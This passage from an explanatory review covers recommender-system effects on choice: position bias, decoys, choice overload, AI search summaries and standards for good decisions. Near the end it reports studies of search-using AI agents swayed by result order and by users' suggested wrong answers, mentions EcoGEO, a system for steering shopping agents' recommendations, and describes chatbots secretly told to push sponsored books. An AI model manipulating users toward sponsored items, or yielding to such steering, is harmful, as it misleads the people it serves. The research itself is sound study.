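These results call for caution because the data include only searches with at least one click, so people who looked at the list and gave up are missing. Expedia also included more searches that ended in a booking than would occur naturally. Ursu argues that this doesn't distort comparisons between positions, though it makes the absolute booking rates unreliable. The finding about bookings is weaker still because travelers chose what to click, even though Expedia randomized the positions. People who scroll to the 25th hotel may be more determined to book than people who click on the first. If so, their determination could hide a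 small advantage for hotels at the top.

The hotel and film results are compatible because people had different information in each case. Travelers learn nothing about a hotel from its random position, and they can find plenty of information on the hotel's own page before paying. A MovieLens top pick comes with a personal prediction about a film the user can't judge until after watching it.

### Songs with download counts

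A recommendation can also change what later users see, through the feedback loop. On a real service this process happens only once, so no one can tell whether a hit would have been a hit anyway. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by running the same market several times. Their website, MusicLab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, over two experiments.

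Participants picked songs to listen to, rated them, and could then download them. The researchers randomly assigned some people to an independent group, which saw only the names of the songs and bands. They randomly divided everyone else among eight "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, any large difference between them had to come from chance and from people responding to earlier downloads.

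The first experiment displayed the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each participant. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, while the independent group saw a column in random order.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. Inequality was greater in the second experiment, where the download counts also determined the order of the songs.

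Success also became less predictable. The researchers measured this by averaging the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. A song with 10% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, for example, had a difference of eight percentage points for that pair. The average difference was larger among the eight worlds than between random halves of the independent group, and larger still in the second experiment.

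Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. Better songs did better on average, but songs of similar quality had very different results from one world to another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. This measure of quality is limited because it reflects what these listeners chose when they couldn't see each other's choices. A different audience might have preferred other songs.

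Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, attributes the result to position bias combined with a feedback loop, in which early downloads move a song up the list. That explanation fits the second experiment but not the first, where the order was random and showing download counts was enough to make success more unequal. The second experiment changed the layout, the order and the prominence of the counts together, so we can't tell from it how much position added.

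MusicLab was also much simpler than a real music service. It had few songs, each person could take part only once, and participants couldn't discuss the music with each other. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention also play a part.

### AI answers above search results

Google now places an AI Overview, a short answer written by AI, above the links on many search pages. This changes what people see first and may give them the information they were looking for. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) registered an experiment in which a browser extension hides these answers from some users at random. A third group would get AI Mode, Google's more conversational form of search.

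Researchers recruited over 1,000 people and followed them for two weeks in early 2026. They report in ProMarket that when an AI Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary links to other websites fell by 39.8%. Searches in which the user clicked on nothing rose by 34.5%. Clicks on sponsored links and the number of searches didn't change.

These are large effects from a single addition to the page, but it is hard to tell whether they were good or bad for users. Someone who finds a city's population in the answer has no reason to click, and may leave just as quickly if the figure is wrong. According to ISB's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, people with and without the summaries reported almost identical satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding answers. In both groups, those who clicked through spent similar amounts of time on the websites they reached,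 so publishers lost visits without getting more valuable ones in return. None of these measures shows whether the answers people got were correct.

"Good abandonment" is when someone finds what they need on a search results page and leaves without clicking. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) reports on 12 randomized experiments testing a score that includes predicted good abandonment. In one trial of a new ranking model, click-based measures improved while predicted good abandonment declined. In another trial, a click measure got worse while predicted good abandonment improved. Click counts can therefore make a change look better or worse for users than it is. But the score is also a prediction, and its agreement with later engagement doesn't prove that it captures satisfaction.

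Other experiments on AI search also found fewer clicks. An August 2026 paper by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, discussed in Lazuk's *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (2026), found fewer visits to publishers and no improvement in user experience. In a field trial described in Dobler's *Studie* (2026), a report for a German trade site, people who used only AI Mode for a week clicked through to websites 18.8 percentage points less often.

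On a news site, AI answers can also change which articles people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzes an experiment that The Washington Post ran in October and November 2024. Of 37,561 readers who used the site's search, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the usual results, citing up to five articles. The rest searched the same archive but saw only the usual results. The AI answers spread readers' collective attention over a more diverse set of articles and gave them more reading in common. In MusicLab, by contrast, a prominent signal concentrated attention on fewer items. The two groups differed slightly before they searched, by more than chance would explain, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimates.

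### Whether a changed choice is a better one

A recommender has to change some of people's choices to be useful. A recommendation that changes someone's choice may help them, because they may learn something true from it, such as that a film with a dull poster suits their taste.

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, make this idea precise. A person without a recommendation picks the item with the highest expected value, given what they believe. A recommendation changes those beliefs, and perhaps the pick. Its benefit can be written as:

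benefit = value of the item chosen with the recommendation − value of the item chosen without it

Suppose a user expects to give film X four stars and films Y and Z three stars each. Without recommendations, they watch X and give it four. Recommending X would have changed nothing, however accurate the prediction. If the system instead predicts 4.5 stars for Y, and the user watches it and agrees, the recommendation gains them half a star. If the system predicts 4.5 for Z, and the user watches it but gives it 2.5, they lose a star and a half compared with watching X. In the MovieLens experiment, either switch would count as one more recommended film watched.

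To estimate this benefit for real users, researchers need to know what people would have chosen without help. Aridor and colleagues collected users' beliefs about films on MovieLens from March 2023 to May 2024, by asking about eight films in a row on the home page. Researchers can use the answers, unlike ordinary ratings, to distinguish someone who avoids a film because they are unsure about it from someone who already knows they dislike that kind of film. But users chose whether to answer, and the survey covered only part of the catalogue, with a bias toward popular films. After a few months, the researchers cut the monthly pool from roughly 10,000 films to about 1,100 because of the response rate.

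MovieLens has no commercial reason to inflate its predictions, so the true-information argument is plausible there. That argument can't explain the extra bookings at the top of Expedia's random lists, because a hotel's position gave no information about it. Travelers who booked an early hotel may still have saved time. Ursu used her model to simulate ordering hotels by their estimated value to travelers, and found that this would nearly double the benefit travelers got from searching. At least 40% of that benefit came from less effort. These results depend on the model correctly estimating what travelers value from their clicks and bookings.

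People also respond to false information about popularity. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later MusicLab experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers reversed the songs' popularity rankings so that the least downloaded appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A rise in downloads after a recommendation is therefore poor evidence that the recommendation was accurate.

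Researchers can test for a benefit more directly if they know which product suits each participant, as Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) did in a large preregistered online experiment. When everyone agreed on which product was better, showing ratings led more people to choose it. When tastes differed, algorithmic recommendations and ratings filtered to suit the person helped, but unfiltered ratings didn't. In the laptop shop, good ratings could steer shoppers from D to B, but they would help much less in choosing between A and B, where the better buy depends on the shopper.

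## Which cognitive biases affect the choice among the options shown?

The choice between A and B is close. A shopper who isn't sure whether four more hours of battery life are worth $300 may be swayed by which other laptops are on the page and by the order, number and labels of the options. None of these changes the price or battery life of A or B.

### The decoy effect

Adding an option that hardly anyone wants can change which of the other options people prefer. Psychologists call this the decoy effect, or attraction effect. One existing option, the target, must dominate the added option, while another, the competitor, must not. Laptop D is such a decoy, with B as its target and A as the competitor. If 40 out of 100 shoppers buy B when the page shows only A and B, and 50 buy B when it also shows D, the decoy has raised B's share by ten percentage points.

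*No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanations of the attraction effect into two types. In the first, the decoy changes how much weight people give to each attribute. Without D, prices run from $600 to $900, so the $300 gap between A and B spans the whole range. D stretches the range to $950, so the same gap covers only 86% of it and may feel smaller. In the second, people look for a choice that is easy to justify instead of weighing the attributes, and B's clear win over D gives them a reason to choose B. The second type fits better with findings that the effect is stronger in people who put more faith in intuition, and that stretching the range further doesn't reliably strengthen the effect.

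Teppan and Felfernig tested decoys on savings accounts in a paper for the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011). In 535 online sessions, students imagined that they had €5,000 to save and chose one of three accounts. Some also saw a fourth account, the decoy, which paid 0.1 percentage points less interest than one of the three and locked the money away for just as long.

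| Target account | Interest | Months locked away | Rise in its share with a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.8% | 12 | 1.5 points |
| Second | 4.4% | 6 | 12.1 points |
| Third | 4.0% | 0 | 6.8 points |

Only the 12.1-point rise was statistically significant. People tended to prefer higher interest to earlier access. This may explain why the first account gained so little, since a decoy has less influence on people with strong preferences.

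The same students also chose among bonds, gold and mixed funds, of which mixed funds were the riskiest. Adding shares, which offered higher returns at more risk, made mixed funds a compromise and led more students to choose them. This compromise effect is related to the decoy effect but doesn't require a dominated option.

A second experiment used real accounts from an Austrian consumer site, with about 50 people in each group. When there were only two accounts, 34% of people picked the four-year one. Adding a slightly worse four-year account raised this to 48%, though with groups this small the rise could be chance. Adding a decoy for the two-year account didn't raise that account's share, because 18% of people chose the decoy itself. Teppan and Felfernig think the decoy's bank had a better reputation, so the decoy would not have been dominated for anyone who cared about reputation. Whether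 an option is a decoy depends on everything that matters to the person, including attributes the researchers left out.

Rafai and colleagues ran a much larger test on a flight search site in 2019. The site normally highlighted the cheapest and the fastest flights above the full list. For some users it also highlighted a third flight, labeled "Featured", as a decoy for one of those two. The main analysis covers 146,851 searches by about 44,000 users. About 17% of users selected a flight at least once, and about 5% selected the cheapest or the fastest, with or without the decoy. Where the researchers could choose at random which of the two flights the decoy would target, about 2% of users picked the target and about 2% picked the competitor. The target did significantly better in only one of 12 subgroups, people searching more than 28 days before departure, and one such result in 12 could easily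 be luck.

The decoy flight was already in the full list for everyone, so highlighting it was a weaker change than adding a new product to a page. Flights also differ in airline and departure time, and a flight that is worse on price and duration may still suit someone. But most recommender systems also pick from existing items that differ in many ways.

Researchers were already disputing the decoy effect before this test. By 2014, several failed replications had led them to ask whether it occurs outside experiments in which people compare a few options on two numbers. Huber, who had introduced the effect with colleagues in 1982, accepted that such experiments may be a poor guide to shopping in physical stores. He and his co-authors argued that online shops are closer to the experiments because they often reduce quality to a numerical rating. The flight site also presented its options largely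 as numbers, yet the effect didn't appear there.

A decoy may even lower demand for its target when the list is presented as matching the person's taste. In the laboratory experiment behind *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, people rated films and then saw five recommendations. Adding a decoy raised demand for its target when the recommendations weren't personalized, but lowered it when they were. The proposed explanation is that a poor film in a personalized list makes people doubt the system. This can't explain the flight result, because the highlighted flights weren't personalized.

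### Decoys in search results

Decoys can also arise by accident, when a search engine returns two similar pages of different quality. Chen and Sakai (2023), in *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction*, looked for such pairs in the records of two laboratory studies of web search. They counted a result as a decoy if it closely resembled another result within five places and outside assessors had rated it at least two grades less relevant than that result.

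Results with a decoy got more clicks than similar results without one. After adjusting for position, task and user, the odds of a click were about 44% higher in one dataset and 24% higher in the other. Odds are the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click, so a 44% rise would take a result from a 20% chance of a click to about 26%. The paper reports these increases as 36.3% and 21.7%, but those figures are regression coefficients on a logarithmic scale, not percentages. Usefulness scores were also about 0.15 points higher, on a scale up to 4. Part of this difference may reflect the extra clicks, because the researchers gave every unclicked result a score of zero. Viewing time didn't differ significantly.

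*Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) added a third dataset, in which a decoy more than doubled the odds of a click. In that dataset, results with a decoy got more clicks, over a minute more viewing time and usefulness scores about half a point higher on the three easier tasks, but these differences disappeared on the three harder ones. Decoys had a larger effect on usefulness scores when people knew little about the topic, but not a significantly larger one on clicks or viewing time.

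The researchers suggest that hard tasks make people think more carefully, while unfamiliar topics lead them to take shortcuts. That is possible, but the dataset has only six tasks, and two of the three hard tasks were also among the three least familiar. Some other difference between the tasks could explain the pattern. Decoys were not added at random in any of the three datasets, so results with a poor near-duplicate may differ from other results in ways that the adjustments miss. Clicking the better of two similar pages also isn't necessarily a mistake.

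Engineers can reduce the number of such pairs without making the results worse. Chen, Liu and colleagues propose a score for how vulnerable a search model is to the decoy effect, given the quality of its results. On 97 test topics, two of the more accurate models were also less vulnerable.

### Order effects on memory and comparison

In Ursu's hotel experiment, position affected which hotels people opened. Order could also affect people who look at every option, by changing what they remember and how they compare the options. People tend to remember the first and last items in a sequence better than those in the middle (the primacy and recency effects).

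*The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem* (Schedl, Lesota and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which users voted more often for recommended science stories that appeared first or last, with a much larger advantage for those that appeared first. It also cites evidence that a product's place in a list affects what people remember about it and how likely they are to select it.

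Votes don't separate memory from attention, because someone who votes for the first story may not have read any others. To isolate the effect of order on comparison, researchers need to know that people looked at all the options. The hotel data come a little closer, since they show which pages people opened. Once someone had opened a hotel's page, the hotel's position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. So order may matter most before people start comparing, at least on a site where they can go back and check the details.

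Order can also change how an option looks next to its neighbors. If the shop lists its laptops from the most expensive to the cheapest, D comes first at $950, and B at $900 looks like a saving. This is a form of anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first information they see. A predicted rating can also anchor the rating people later give an item. A decent option can seem poor beside an outstanding one, which is called the contrast effect. Schedl and colleagues list anchoring and the contrast effect among the biases that need more study in recommender systems.

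Randomizing the order prevents these effects from favoring any one option overall. Teppan and Felfernig did this with the real savings accounts, and a shop could do the same with products it considers about equally suitable.

### Choice overload

Choice overload occurs when having more options makes people less likely to choose anything, or less happy with what they choose. Extra options can have this effect even though people are free to ignore them, because looking takes time and giving up one good option for another can be unpleasant. Someone who leaves a page of 40 laptops without buying may therefore be making a reasonable decision.

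A recommender system can make choosing harder by recommending many good items. Choosing among 20 films that all suit a person is much harder than choosing from a list of one excellent film and 19 dull ones. Researchers tested this in an online experiment, using MovieLens data to recommend either five or 20 films of high or low quality. People found large sets of good films more attractive but also more difficult to choose from. These effects offset each other, so people given the large sets of good films were not necessarily happier with their choice than those given a smaller set. They also searched more and took longer. "Overload" is too strong a word for this result, since the extra films mainly failed to make people happier with their choice.

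Variety may matter more than the number of options. Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg (2016), in *Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction*, found that people were as satisfied with small, varied sets of films as with the usual top-ranked lists, and that choosing from the varied sets took less effort.

Meta-analyses differ on when choice overload occurs. One combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants, and found an average effect of almost zero, though the results varied a lot. It identified no condition sufficient to produce overload. A later one, covering 99 observations and 7,202 participants, found that the effect of a large assortment depends on four factors: how complex the options are, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are about their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve. Meurer analyzed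 112 observations of 13,156 participants from studies conducted between 2000 and 2019 and found the largest effects on regret and on the complexity of the choice.

These results are less contradictory than they seem. If large sets help people who know what they want and hurt people who don't, the average effect could easily be near zero. But an analyst who sorts old experiments by enough characteristics will find some patterns by luck, so new experiments are a better test of this explanation.

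*The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment with 1.6 million customers of an online retail platform. The researchers varied how many products the platform recommended to people it was trying to win back after an earlier visit. As the number increased, the chance that someone bought one of the products first rose and then fell. Up to 64% of the fall came from people not clicking on any product at all. This is good evidence that a longer list can reduce sales, but we can't tell from it whether the people who bought nothing missed a useful product or avoided one they didn't need.

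Another field experiment, with 23,165 customers of two online shops, tested whether too many attractive products make choosing harder. Its altered algorithm placed only the most appealing products first, followed by less attractive ones. There was no sign that this hurt people's choices.

### Defaults and labels

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing, such as a laptop the shop has already ticked. People may keep it because changing it takes effort, or because they think the shop is recommending it. In the preface to the 2011 workshop papers, Felfernig and colleagues write that defaults, like decoys, can significantly change which items people select. They are summarizing theories from psychology, not reporting an experimental result about recommender systems.

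Researchers could measure the effect of the default in the laptop shop by randomly preselecting A for some shoppers, B for others and nothing for the rest. Any large difference in sales between the groups would then come from the default. Preselecting D would be an even clearer test, since B dominates it.

A label marks an option without selecting it. The MovieLens top picks raised viewing, but they combined a label with a predicted rating and a prominent place on the page. The flight experiment gives a little evidence about labels alone. Some searches had no possible decoy, so Rafai and colleagues chose the "Featured" flight at random. Highlighting it didn't change how many people selected a flight. Unlike "Cheapest", "Featured" gives people no reason to choose a flight.

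Other labels, such as "sponsored", can put people off. Mousavi (2023), in *Studying User Behavior in Digital Platforms*, found that people reacted negatively to sponsored items in personalized recommendations even when the items matched their preferences, and more strongly when the system presented them as a close match. Paying to promote a film doesn't make it worse, so people who avoid it may miss something they would enjoy. But suspicion is reasonable if the payment might have influenced the recommendation. People can also make the opposite mistake and follow a recommendation for an inferior product.

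### The case for useful biases

Schedl and colleagues object to treating cognitive biases only as faults. They point out that psychologists have begun to recognize benefits, such as faster learning and decisions. They argue that a recommender system could serve people better by taking certain biases into account, and they support this with three small experiments.

The first concerns the feature-positive effect, people's tendency to notice what is present more than what is absent. The researchers trained a model to match job advertisements with CVs. Schedl, Lesota and Masoudian explain in a fuller version of the paper that GPT-4o wrote the CVs from real biographies. When the researchers removed adjectives from the advertisements, the model rejected more candidates it had correctly matched before, although "a passionate dentist" and "a dentist" describe the same job. They then took suitable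 candidates the model had rejected and put different adjectives into the advertisements. The match score rose for 52.0% of these pairs of candidates and advertisements and fell for 39.4%, and 12.9% of the pairs became matches.

This experiment shows that one model was sensitive to wording, but it didn't test whether people have the bias. It also covered only suitable candidates, so the new adjectives might have made unsuitable ones look better too. The suggestion to let recruiters see how the pool of candidates changes when they reword an advertisement is still sensible.

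The second experiment tested for the Ikea effect, people's tendency to value something more if they put effort into it. Of 88 people who both made and played playlists, 48 said they played their own more often than other people's, while 18 said the opposite. But people fill their playlists with songs they already like, so they would probably prefer them even if effort had no effect. A better test would compare how much people like the same playlist when they helped make it and when they didn't.

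The third experiment used music listening records from 11,776 people to study cultural homophily, a preference for things from one's own culture. Finnish songs made up 2.3% of the catalogue but 17.0% of what Finnish users played. Listeners in all ten countries played more domestic music than they would have by choosing at random. Language, local radio and concerts could explain much of this. Liking Finnish music isn't a cognitive bias by the definition used here, because it violates no standard of good reasoning.

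Whatever causes such preferences, a service could use data on them to correct its recommendations. Swedish music made up 15.9% of Swedish users' listening but only 10.2% of their recommendations. After 20 rounds of a simulated feedback loop, its share of recommendations had fallen to 8.8%. Brazilian users, by contrast, got a larger share of domestic music in their recommendations than in their listening.

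None of the three experiments tested whether using a bias helps people make better choices. Such a test is needed because a decoy can make people more confident in their decisions, according to Teppan and Felfernig. If D persuades a shopper who works at a desk to buy B instead of the cheaper A, the shopper may feel surer about a worse choice. Teppan and Felfernig were developing a filter to find biased sets of options and correct them by adding or removing items.

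### Letting an AI agent choose

An AI agent has to decide what to search for, which results to open and when to stop, even though it doesn't get tired of reading a long list and can compare every price. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether the order of results affects these agents' answers. They tested ten language models using made-up facts, so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training.

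One question was who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first search returned three short documents, one supporting the right name, one supporting a wrong name and one irrelevant. The researchers ran each question twice, swapping the first two documents, so any consistent difference in the answers came from the order.

Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models give the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 percentage points more often. The direction of the effect is unclear for the tenth, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing. The table shows five of the other nine.

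| Model | Rise in wrong answers, in points | Trials in which it picked no answer |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 89% |

A small effect doesn't always mean a model handled the evidence well. GLM-5 usually declined to pick an answer, which counted as not giving the wrong one.

Xiao and Yu found no order effect in nine of the ten models when they gave the models all the relevant documents in full. The comparison isn't exact, because models that had to search could take only three actions, enough for one search and two documents. In the symposium example, three documents supported the right name and two the wrong one, so an agent that opened one of each would see a tie. The order of the results may have broken the tie, and agents allowed more actions might do better.

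Some models avoided the wrong answer once they had opened the right document. Claude Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer after opening that document, but did so 43% of the time when it hadn't opened it. MiniMax M2.5 still chose the wrong answer in 66% of the trials in which it had opened the right document. An instruction to read more would therefore help some agents more than others.

An agent can also pick up a bias from its user. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. This cut accuracy by 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose searches turned up less evidence for the right answer. It had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5 or two other Claude models. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading answer raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened more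 of the opposing evidence.

Earlier work can also make an agent less likely to change its approach. After ten searches down a dead end, Qwen3-Next changed its approach in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long but neutral search history. The effect was much smaller in seven other models, at 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and close to zero in MiniMax M2.5.

These were factual questions with one right answer, so the figures can't be applied directly to shopping. Shopping agents face a further problem because sellers have a reason to influence them. Xiao and Yu mention EcoGEO, a 2026 system that coordinates search entries and the pages they link to, to shape an agent's browsing and product recommendations.

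An agent in the laptop shop could avoid the decoy with a simple program that checks each laptop against every other and removes D as soon as it finds B. This check can't decide between A and B, because the agent would have to know whether the shopper works at a desk or on trains, and how much money the extra hours are worth to them. Jameson and colleagues argue for this kind of reason that people should usually stay involved in the choice, and that leaving them out makes sense only in extreme cases.

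## What is a good decision, and why is it hard to measure?

A researcher who wants to know whether a recommender improved a shopper's decision must first define what makes one decision better than another. There are at least seven possible standards, and none works in every situation.

### Avoiding dominated options

The least controversial standard is that people shouldn't choose a dominated option. To apply it, researchers need to know which attributes matter and whether people prefer more or less of each, but not how much weight anyone gives them. Researchers can also plant dominated options in an experiment and count how many people choose them.

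*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) applies tests of this kind to AI shopping agents. In some trials, one listing is cheaper than otherwise identical ones, and in others, one has a slightly higher average rating. The agent gets no instruction to favor price or ratings, but each set of listings has only one right answer.

By this standard, choosing D is the only mistake a laptop shopper can make. It isn't a mistake for someone who works at a desk to spend an extra $300 on B for battery life they will never use. Dominance also becomes rarer as products have more attributes to compare. If the attributes are unrelated and each of two products is equally likely to be ahead on any of them, the chance that one product dominates the other falls from 1 in 2 with two attributes to 1 in 256 with nine.

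The test can also mislead if the researcher leaves out something that matters to people, such as a bank's reputation in Teppan and Felfernig's savings experiment.

### Fit with stated weights

*Consumer Decision Making on the Web* (2014) defines a better decision by price and by fit, the match between a product's attributes and the consumer's needs. Most people care about both, so a researcher has to find out how much of one they would give up for the other. Suppose product B costs $300 more than product A and offers four extra hours. B is the better buy for anyone who values an hour at more than $75. A shopper who values an hour at $50 would be $100 better off with A, while one who values it at $100 would be $100 better off with B.

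The general version of this calculation is the weighted additive rule:

score = (weight₁ × value on attribute 1) + (weight₂ × value on attribute 2) + other terms

In *The Interactive Choice Aid*, Reisen and Hoffrage (2010) build the rule into a shopping tool and note that researchers commonly regard the rule as the "gold standard" for rational choice. Users place attributes in a column, and the higher they place one, the more it counts.

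Prices are in dollars and battery life is in hours, so any such tool has to put them on a common scale. One simple method gives the best option on each attribute a 1 and the worst a 0. If the shopper says that price and battery life matter equally, and only A and B are on the page, each laptop scores 0.50. Adding D stretches the price range to $950, which raises B's price score from 0 to 0.14 and its total to 0.57, while A stays at 0.50. The method now ranks B above A, although nothing about A, B or the shopper has changed. A researcher who used it to detect decoy effects would have built one into the measure. Reisen and Hoffrage scale each attribute by its average and spread instead, but on these three laptops their method also scores A and B equally without D and B higher with it.

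Asking what an extra hour is worth in dollars avoids the problem, but Jameson and colleagues point out that people often find it tiring and frustrating to think about such trade-offs. The rule also assumes that every hour is worth the same, but the ninth might get a traveler through a flight while the twelfth might be useless.

### Consistency across choices

Economists often infer preferences from what people choose, and call these revealed preferences. A revealed-preference test checks whether one ranking of the options could explain all of a person's choices. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A fails, because no ranking fits all three choices. The researcher needs several choices from the same person but doesn't need to know anything about their tastes.

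Passing the test is weak evidence of good decisions. A person who flips a coin for each of those three choices has a 75% chance of passing, because only two of the eight possible patterns form a cycle. A shopper who always buys the most expensive laptop passes every time, and would choose D whenever it was shown.

Inconsistent choices aren't always a bad sign either. A shopper may prefer A in May and B in September because they have started a job that involves travel. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, argue that revealed preferences are an imperfect guide to people's welfare. Temptation and loss aversion influence choices, and habits can persist when better alternatives exist, so a person's choices can be consistent and still be bad for them.

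### Results and process

Another way to judge a decision is by how things turned out. The trouble is that good decisions sometimes end badly. Suppose two laptops are identical, except that one has a 5% chance of breaking in its first year and the other has a 20% chance. The safer laptop is clearly the better buy. If a researcher follows one buyer of each:

| Result after a year | Share of pairs |
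|---|---|
| Both laptops work | 76% |
| Only the riskier one breaks | 19% |
| Only the safer one breaks | 4% |
| Both break | 1% |

In 77% of pairs, both decisions have the same result. In about one in six of the remaining pairs, the worse decision has the better result. Luck averages out over many buyers, so with 1,000 buyers of each laptop, the researcher would expect about 50 breakages of the safer laptop and 200 of the other. Even then, the comparison is fair only if the two groups of buyers are alike. For example, people who travel a lot may choose the safer laptop and also drop it more often.

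Results can also arrive too late to be useful. A service records a click within seconds, but a saver may need decades to find out how a pension fund performed.

A process standard avoids the problem of luck by judging how people used the information they had. Pu, Chen and Kumar (2008), in *Evaluating product search and recommender systems for E-commerce environments*, used such a standard to compare two ways of searching 50 student apartments. One was a sortable list. The other, example critiquing, let users name an attribute they wanted to improve and others they would compromise on.

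The 22 participants first looked for the apartment they liked most. Pu and colleagues recorded no accuracy score for this task, because "No errors can be defined for such personal choices." Participants then answered four questions with checkable answers, such as finding an apartment about 100 Swiss francs cheaper while compromising on no more than two attributes. The paper's averages imply that people got about half of these questions wrong with the list and about a fifth wrong with example critiquing. Yet more participants felt sure of their answers with the list than with example critiquing.

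Pu and colleagues reason that people who examine more trade-offs make more accurate decisions. That is plausible, but finding an apartment that meets a researcher's specification is different from choosing the right one to live in. More care also isn't always better. Spending an evening to save $5 is a poor use of time for most people, and Jameson and colleagues' criteria for a good choice include keeping effort in proportion to the benefits. A careful process also can't make up for missing options, which is why the traveler who never saw B ended up with D.

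### Staying with a choice, and regretting it

Researchers can also offer people a chance to change their minds. A shopper who has found the right laptop should turn down a free swap. This test doesn't require the researcher to know the shopper's tastes, and it can compare A with B. But people may keep what they have because they are used to it or don't want to think about the choice again. The test also compares the purchase only with the alternatives offered.

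*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a version of this test. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a Kindle book to receive, using either a search page or an AI chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and told some of the chatbots to persuade people to pick those. Afterward, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. This measure is coarse because it shows only whether a book was worth more than $1 to the reader, not how much more.

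The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share of readers keeping their book barely changed in the search page group, but fell by about five percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots. Some of these readers may have realized they would have preferred another book. Others may have resented the persuasion, which is how Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop. The books were the same as before, so regret can reflect how a person came to choose something as well as what they chose.

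Another reason absence of regret is weak evidence of a good decision is that people can't regret missing an option they have never heard of. A traveler who doesn't know about B has no reason to regret buying D. People can also regret a sensible decision because of bad luck, like the buyer whose safer laptop broke.

### Eventual satisfaction

Jameson and colleagues define a good outcome as one the chooser "is (or would be) satisfied with in retrospect", after acquiring the most relevant knowledge and experience. They treat this satisfaction as the goal of a recommender system.

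This view has several advantages. The shopper has to use the laptop, and will notice things that no analyst listed, such as an uncomfortable keyboard. Satisfaction can rank A against B for a particular person. It also applies to films and songs, which seldom clearly dominate one another. And it leaves people free to ignore the system, because by this standard someone who rejects every recommendation and ends up happy has still chosen well.

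The words "or would be" cause the difficulty. The traveler who bought D gave it five stars, so they are satisfied, but they might not be if they learned about B. If the most relevant knowledge includes the options the shop didn't display, the standard is sensible, but an ordinary customer survey can't measure whether a decision meets it. If it doesn't include them, a survey can measure satisfaction, but buying D then counts as a good decision.

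The standard also doesn't specify when to ask people how they feel about a choice. They may feel differently about a meal the next day than just after eating it, or about a laptop in its third year than in its first week. Jameson and colleagues call their goal an idealization and acknowledge that some designers have other aims, such as persuading people to eat healthier food or to buy a particular company's products.

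### Changing tastes and conflicting aims

All of these standards are easier to apply when people know what they want before they start, but Jameson and colleagues argue that people often work out their criteria while choosing. In their example, a tourist buying a French-English dictionary app may not know how many entries a good one needs, and a recommender could help by suggesting at least 30,000. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* includes this kind of help in its definition of a recommendation agent, which should help consumers understand their own preferences as well as suggest products.

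This help can be valuable, but it makes the result harder to judge. Suppose a shopper would pay $60 for an extra hour of battery life, so A suits them better. The shop then asks how often they work away from a power socket. After thinking about it, they would pay $90, so B suits them better. The question may have reminded them of a real need, or it may have made a minor inconvenience seem important. Whether a researcher calls B a mistake or a success depends on whether they measure the shopper's weights before or after the question. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) criticizes recommender research for assuming that preferences are stable, and proposes treating them as noisy and dependent on context.

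People's aims can also conflict. Jameson and colleagues write that, besides a good outcome and reasonable effort, people tend to want to avoid unpleasant thoughts and to be able to justify their choice. In their example, a car buyer deciding whether to save money by leaving out an optional safety feature has to think about a family member getting hurt. A recommender that makes the decision spares the buyer that thought, but the buyer may then never consider whether the feature is worth the money. Being able to justify a choice can also conflict with choosing well, for example when there is a decoy on the page.

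When judging a decision, it is easy to leave out the time and money it took. Uğurel and Yabe describe someone who drives across town through heavy traffic to a highly rated restaurant and leaves wishing they had gone to a nearby cafe. The restaurant may have been the better place to eat, but the evening as a whole was worse. Their measure of a good outing therefore subtracts the time and money spent on travel from the enjoyment.

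### How much of the loss happens before the choice

Most of these standards give different answers depending on which options a researcher counts. Suppose that an extra hour of battery life is worth $150 to the traveler who bought D after seeing only A and D:

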